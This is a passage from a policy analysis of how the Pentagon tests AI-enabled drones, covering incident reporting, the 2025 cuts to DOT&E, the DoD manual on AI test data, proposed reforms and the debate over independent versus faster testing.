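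Each incident report should give the software version, production batch, weather, last commands and the drone's logs, and should reach every unit with the same version within a day. Units should also report near misses, and soldiers should be able to report their own mistakes without punishment. Public databases can't replace these reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* covers the capsizing, and OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) covers both boat accidents, but neither summary contains the technical detail another crew would need to avoid a repeat.

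New procedures are enough to restart after a stop if a person pressed the wrong button. If software sent the command, the maker has to repair it and testers have to recreate the original failure. The Navy introduced new procedures after the June capsizing, and a boat collision followed within weeks. If the Reuters source is right that poor communication between onboard and outside software contributed to both accidents, testing that connection across the fleet after the capsizing might have prevented the collision.

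Metz told the Senate Armed Services Committee that companies may retrain the AI models in their drones every night or every week. Testing each weekly version with even 59 live flights would require more than 3,000 flights a year for one type of drone. The company can keep retraining at that pace in its laboratory, but the service should choose a version every month or two and send it back to the first-stage unit. The other units should keep the old version until the new one passes, and every unit should be able to reinstall the old version if the new one causes problems in the field.

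## Deciding who checks the tests: oversight and reform

Officials who release a drone to troops in stages still depend on whoever flew the tests and counted the failures. That may be the firm, the buyer or a separate test organisation. In some programmes, an independent office reviews their records.

| Arrangement | Gain | Weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor tests | Fastest, because engineers can repair a fault the same day | The firm picks the tests and may lose sales by reporting a failure | Most AFWERX prototypes |
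| The buyer tests | Fairly quick, and shows whether the product suits its users | An official who has promised a delivery date may judge the result | DIU, unless the agreement names another tester; iDEX user trials |
| A separate test organisation runs the trial | More credible, with trained crews and proper instruments | Needs range time, and the buyer may still choose the questions | DGQA inspections in India; the Test Resource Management Center in Drone Dominance |
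| An independent office reviews the evidence | Most credible, because its staff gain nothing from a purchase | Adds a step, and cannot recover data that nobody recorded | DOT&E, for programmes on its oversight list |

None of the three schemes includes a routine independent review. iDEX comes closest, since the armed service runs the user trial and separate inspectors check quality, but both belong to the ministry that will pay for the product.

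An example with invented numbers shows how much a separate tester could help. Suppose that one drone in five has a dangerous fault and that every sound drone passes. If vendors run the test and miss the fault 80% of the time, 17% of the drones that pass still have it, compared with 20% before the test. That share falls to 11% if a hurried buyer runs the test and misses the fault half the time, and to 5% if a separate team misses it 20% of the time. A firm's engineers may be the best people to find a fault in their own product, but they have less reason to look for it just before a sale, or to report it.

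NATO's accelerator for start-ups, DIANA, gives the firms it selects access to a network of around 200 test centres in member countries. A small firm can therefore get results from a laboratory that doesn't profit from its sales, although no armed force has to act on them. JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that Britain's Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, requires each part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for its AI. A similar rule would help with American prototype agreements, where it can be unclear who is responsible for the evidence. But the British officers aren't independent, because they work for the organisation that wants the system.

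### DOT&E and the cuts of May 2025

DOT&E staff approve the operational test plans for programmes on the office's oversight list, and later analyse the data separately from the service's own test agency. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. It gave DOT&E responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after allegations that Army officials had misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

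On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), his memorandum, said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

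Accounts of the office's size before the order differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people, 82 of them civilians. GAO's June 2026 review listed 89 authorised civilian posts. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), also signed by Representative Donald Norcross, cites GAO for a figure of 126. Civilian numbers fell by 63% to 76%, depending on the count. GAO's table shows 45 posts in January 2026, but the office may not have grown, since the order's 30 civilians and 15 military staff also total 45.

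The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even so, on GAO's figures, the average number of programmes per civilian post rose from three to almost six immediately after the cut. Action officers, who each follow a set of programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, unfamiliar kinds of weapon, or both. GAO (2026) also found that the end of contractor support disrupted access to test data for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the records.

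Supporters of the order see it as a chance to concentrate on what the law requires. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) describes it as a reform meant to increase agility and reduce bureaucratic friction. Some duplication was surely wasteful, but a second analysis of the same test is deliberate, because the service that ran the test may want the weapon to pass.

Critics argue that the cuts won't save money overall. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the cost of fielding faulty weapons will eventually far exceed the savings. To justify the money, the office would have to prevent about $300 million of waste a year, roughly the value of six first-place long-range drone orders. That seems achievable for an office that reviews aircraft and warships, but neither side has published a calculation. As of May 2026, according to the lawmakers'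 letter, the Pentagon had not given Congress an analysis to justify the cuts. GAO's findings concern the capacity to catch faults and don't show that a faulty weapon has reached troops because of the cuts.

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, including money for outside research support. Warren and Norcross say the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing its workload and staffing, and nothing public since suggests that the Pentagon has reversed the cuts.

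Amy Henninger became director of DOT&E on 23 March 2026, after almost ten months under an acting official, according to the office's *Directors, Past & Present*. At her Senate hearing, she promised to press for "automation everywhere" she could, but not at the expense of live testing, as Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) reported. Automation can run a new recognition model on thousands of old images overnight, but a person still has to review the test plan and reject it if, for example, it contains no abort orders.

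DOT&E also made 25 years of its annual reports harder for the public to find when it removed the links from its website on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", in a statement quoted by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The reports were unclassified and had been public for years, although an enemy could perhaps learn something by combining many of them. The files were still on the site on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO has posted copies. POGO argues that the removal appears to break laws that require such reports to have an unclassified version for Congress and to be accessible to the public. Warren and Norcross asked for the reports to be restored and for answers by 26 August.

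DOT&E had no published role in the Drone Dominance contests, so the cuts mostly removed a chance to extend its oversight to challenge programmes. Congress had been trying to extend that oversight to faster programmes, and provided $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year for more oversight of the "middle tier", the Pentagon's rapid prototyping and rapid fielding pathway. By February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on DOT&E's list, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Action officers told GAO they were worried that the services could use this pathway to avoid some tests. DOT&E now has almost twice as many programmes per person, so it is unlikely to take on drone contests voluntarily.

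### The Pentagon's manual on testing AI

DOT&E wrote the Pentagon's main rules for operational testing of AI, DoD Manual 5000.101, in December 2024, five months before the cuts. The manual deals first with data. It separates four sets of data so that a developer cannot train a model on the questions in its final exam:

- Developers use **training data** to teach the model.
- They use **validation data** to check its progress and adjust its settings.
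- Developers and testers share **test data**, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
- Testers alone hold the **independent test data**, which must reflect real operations and include unfamiliar examples and the possibility of faulty inputs.

For a drone that recognises trucks, the independent test set might include images of trucks under snow, burnt-out trucks and trucks seen through a muddy lens. The programme manager and the testers appoint a trusted agent, who helps maintain the test sets. The test set has to grow as missions change.

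Under the manual, the programme manager must also make sure testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications, and testers should help write contract terms that give them the trained model. In a DIU project, the programme manager has to ask for these before signing.

Testers then examine the model inside the complete system, with its operators. They measure how often it does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and whether users can predict its behaviour and notice when it goes outside its limits. Live-fire tests must include attempts to poison its data, deceive it or extract information from it. After fielding, testers must support ways to detect changes in the incoming data, disengage the system or return to an earlier version. The manual sets no acceptable error rate, so a programme could follow every procedure and still choose a lenient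 pass mark.

The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, an official list of policies, showed the manual in force without changes in July 2026. Whether it covers a challenge prototype is less clear. The Department of Defense applies it to systems on any of its standard acquisition pathways and to "non-standard acquisition systems", for which its only example is missile defence. This list does not name prototype agreements. In practice, the answer probably depends on where the prototype sits:

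| Product | Does the manual apply? |
|---|---|
| DIU prototype inside a service's rapid prototyping programme | Yes, through the programme |
| DIU prototype or AFWERX Phase II project on no pathway | Probably not until a service adopts it on one |
| Drone Dominance orders | Unclear, because they are legally prototypes but go to military units |
| Language model, or a drone trained by trial and error | No, because the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning |
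| iDEX prototype | No, because the manual is American |

Many language models that translate commands for a drone fleet would therefore fall outside the manual even on a standard pathway. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing for autonomous weapons.

An organiser can avoid the uncertainty by writing the useful parts of the manual into the prototype agreement. The independent test set is probably the best place to start, because it costs little and a firm can't easily train for it. Firms' own flights can also be useful, as DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* explains that vendors' results can support an operational assessment if DOT&E has confirmed that they represent real use. The new rules apply to an older programme only when it updates its test plan.

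Organisers could also borrow from the rules for urgent purchases, which cover equipment that a force can field in less than two years. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires the test strategy for such a purchase to include a schedule and plan for testing the equipment after deployment, and to explain how the programme manager will correct known faults. A drone order with the same terms would still go out quickly, but it would set a date for the tests that the contest had left out.

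### Reforms adopted, proposed and reversed

The main American changes affect different steps of a programme, and some work against each other.

| Measure | Status | Step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New joint requirements process, January 2026 | Adopted | Defining the problem | Replaces the previous joint system for stating what a weapon must do |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems, September 2025 | Adopted as advice | Developmental test | More adversarial tests, and better records of what the software did |
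| Cyber testing manual, February 2026 | Adopted | Developmental test | Sets procedures and responsibilities for cyber tests |
| Frequent drone contests and "Game of Drones" events | Adopted | Early trials and selection | More chances to fly, fail and return |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | Adopted | Approval for use | A board can waive requirements that no statute sets |
| Portfolio executives, November 2025 | Adopted | Production and fielding | One official weighs speed, cost and performance across related programmes |
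| GAO's 13 testing recommendations | Proposed | Planning onwards | Testers and users take part from the start |
| Continuous AI benchmarks | Proposed | Before award and after fielding | Firms' models face shared tests repeatedly |
| Autonomous weapon rules in the Senate's 2027 bill | Proposed | Senior review | Puts the review process into law |
| DOT&E's staff and contractor support | Reversed, May 2025 | Independent review | Fewer people examine the evidence |
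| Easy access to DOT&E's public reports | Reversed, July 2026 | After testing | Outsiders have more trouble finding results |

The Pentagon's acquisition reforms mostly give officials more freedom to move quickly. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the new requirements process to 15 January 2026. Challenge programmes already worked from short problem statements, so the new process may change little for them until a winner becomes a permanent programme. Testers then need a clear account of what the product must do, whichever requirements process applies. Portfolio executives should make it easier to fund a good prototype, because they can move money between related projects more easily than the manager of one programme can. But an executive who both answers for delivery dates and decides how much testing is enough faces a conflict of interest.

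The AI strategy could weaken the manual because DOT&E's rules on independent test data and access to models are department policy, not statute. The strategy's waiver board could probably set many of them aside for a particular project. Some waivers could be sensible, such as one that drops a duplicate laboratory test. The board should disclose each waiver's reason and end date, at least to the units that will use the product.

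In December 2025, Congress protected DOT&E's budget on paper through Section 904 of the 2026 act, but it also raised the cost thresholds for major programmes, so fewer of them need an independent operational test. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which was not yet law, has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that destroy small drones. If these standards cover safety as well as the ability to connect, they could give future counter-drone contests a common set of tests.

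Two reforms concern developmental testing. The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends runtime assurance, in which a simpler, well-tested program monitors the AI and takes over if the AI breaks a limit. A drone could have a small separate program that enforces its boundary and its abort command regardless of how its recognition model behaves. That program would be easier to test than the model and would suit a contest gate. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) is a manual that assigns responsibilities, so it has more force than the guidebook, which is only advisory. Whether either applies to a prototype again depends on the agreement.

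The reform firms notice most is more frequent trials. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, Burkardt of the Test Resource Management Center told firms at the May trade show, "I'm doing a competition every six months", and contrasted this with the old model of one contest and one winner for a decade. The center has the skills to run a fair trial, but it would be more convincing as a separate tester if its officers did not also speak of the awards as theirs. The programme also expected to hold a prize challenge for mission autonomy in September, which would be a good place to test aborts and lost links.

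The Air Force's Game of Drones is more like an open day for testing. *Newest sUAS technology demonstrated at Game of Drones 26-2* (Casem, 2026) describes the event at Edwards Air Force Base on 13–16 July 2026, which the base's Experimental Test Force hosted with US-X, a new unit of the agency that manages defence contracts. The events challenge firms to design, assemble and fly a small drone in a single day, and also test swarming, autonomous flight and defences against drones. One aim is to get drones onto the Blue List of approved small drones sooner. Firms can learn a great deal from four days with military testers, but a drone built in a day is better evidence of how quickly its maker can work than of the quality of mass-produced copies.

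### GAO's recommendations and continuous benchmarks

In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for adding practices it favours, such as involving testers early, to the Pentagon's test policies. The recommendations also promote digital twins, which are computer models that exchange data with the real system. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13, although its planned revision of the policies was not due until the end of the year. For a DIU project, the most valuable change would be to have a tester present when officials write the success criteria.

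The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes changes to more steps. Before an award, firms would put their models through standard tasks on a buying platform such as Tradewinds, the Pentagon's marketplace for AI. A team in the Chief Digital and AI Office would then attack the model before troops used it. After deployment, officials would repeat the benchmarks to see whether performance had slipped. A central repository would keep the results for other buyers to use. DIU is seeking some of the same tools through its MYSTIC DEPOT call.

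The proposal also covers people working with AI. It cites a DARPA air-combat programme in which expert test pilots could override the software and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Benchmarking the software alone would not have revealed this.

DIU can now choose a company from a brief and a pitch, so a benchmark before the award would be an improvement. The proposed budget looks small. The federation suggests adding $10 million to an existing $10 million for testing and research, but also says that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions. At that price, the budget would cover only a few models a year, and the plan involves repeating the tests. Shared tasks also leak, so firms will train for the benchmark unless testers withhold some tasks, as the Pentagon's manual requires.

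### The case for lighter testing

Delay can lead to deaths, because soldiers who don't have an attack drone this month may have to approach an enemy position on foot. Suppose a test takes four weeks, and one soldier dies for each week without the drone. Suppose also that the drone has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault that would kill 20 people, and that the test would find the fault 80% of the time. On average the test saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 lives, but four soldiers die during the delay. With these invented figures, a commander should take the untested drone.

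Most of the Drone Dominance drones are meant for training rather than battle. Delaying them four weeks for testing would reduce practice time but probably wouldn't cause deaths, so the test would be worth doing. It would also be worth doing in a war if the testers could finish while the factory was still building the order. Supporters of speed are right that a unit under fire shouldn't have to wait, and an official could release a first batch to such a unit with written limits. Their case for skipping tests on the rest is weaker.

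They also argue that repeated contests produce lessons faster than long tests. Requirements for small drones change about every 45 days, so an aircraft would be obsolete by the end of a two-year test programme. Burkardt made a related point about batteries when he declined to set a standard that might be out of date in two years. The Gauntlet results for range support this argument, since range improved a great deal between February and August.

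But firms learn only from what a contest measures. If no judge orders an abort, firms will learn nothing about aborts from ten contests, and each contest will put more drones into service with their abort function untested. Repetition is a good reason to keep each round short, and it makes it more important to choose well what to measure.

### The case for independent testing

Buyers under deadline tend to accept weak evidence, even when they are honest. Suppose a drone ignores one abort command in 40 flights and the firm blames a loose antenna. An official who has promised drones by the autumn has an incentive to believe the firm, while an independent tester would ask for another 40 flights. The Bradley dispute concerned a service's account of its own vehicle, and the M16 reached troops without adequate testing, according to POGO, and then failed in combat. The pressure is greater in a contest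 because orders follow within days.

Independent testers also have biases. They are likely to be blamed if a weapon fails but seldom if a capability arrives late, so they have reason to ask for more tests than a cheap drone needs. They may also know less than users about what matters in the field. A small central office would struggle to follow dozens of drone models that change every few weeks, even with its former staff. Giving DOT&E full control of every contest would probably slow the contests down badly.

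This is a strong objection to independent control of all testing, but not to independent checks of a few dangerous functions. The firm can test battery life, and soldiers are the best judges of whether a drone is easy to carry. Someone with no stake in the order should check whether the drone aborts on command, behaves safely after losing its link and avoids attacking civilian vehicles.

Such a check need not delay delivery. After the next contest, a service's operational test agency could fly 59 abort trials with each of ten winning entries. A DOT&E officer could review the plan beforehand and the flight logs afterwards. At the first Gauntlet's pace of 400 sorties a week, the 590 flights would take about a week and a half. Under Phase II terms, the first half of the order would be due in two and a half months, leaving about nine weeks to fix any faults the testers find.
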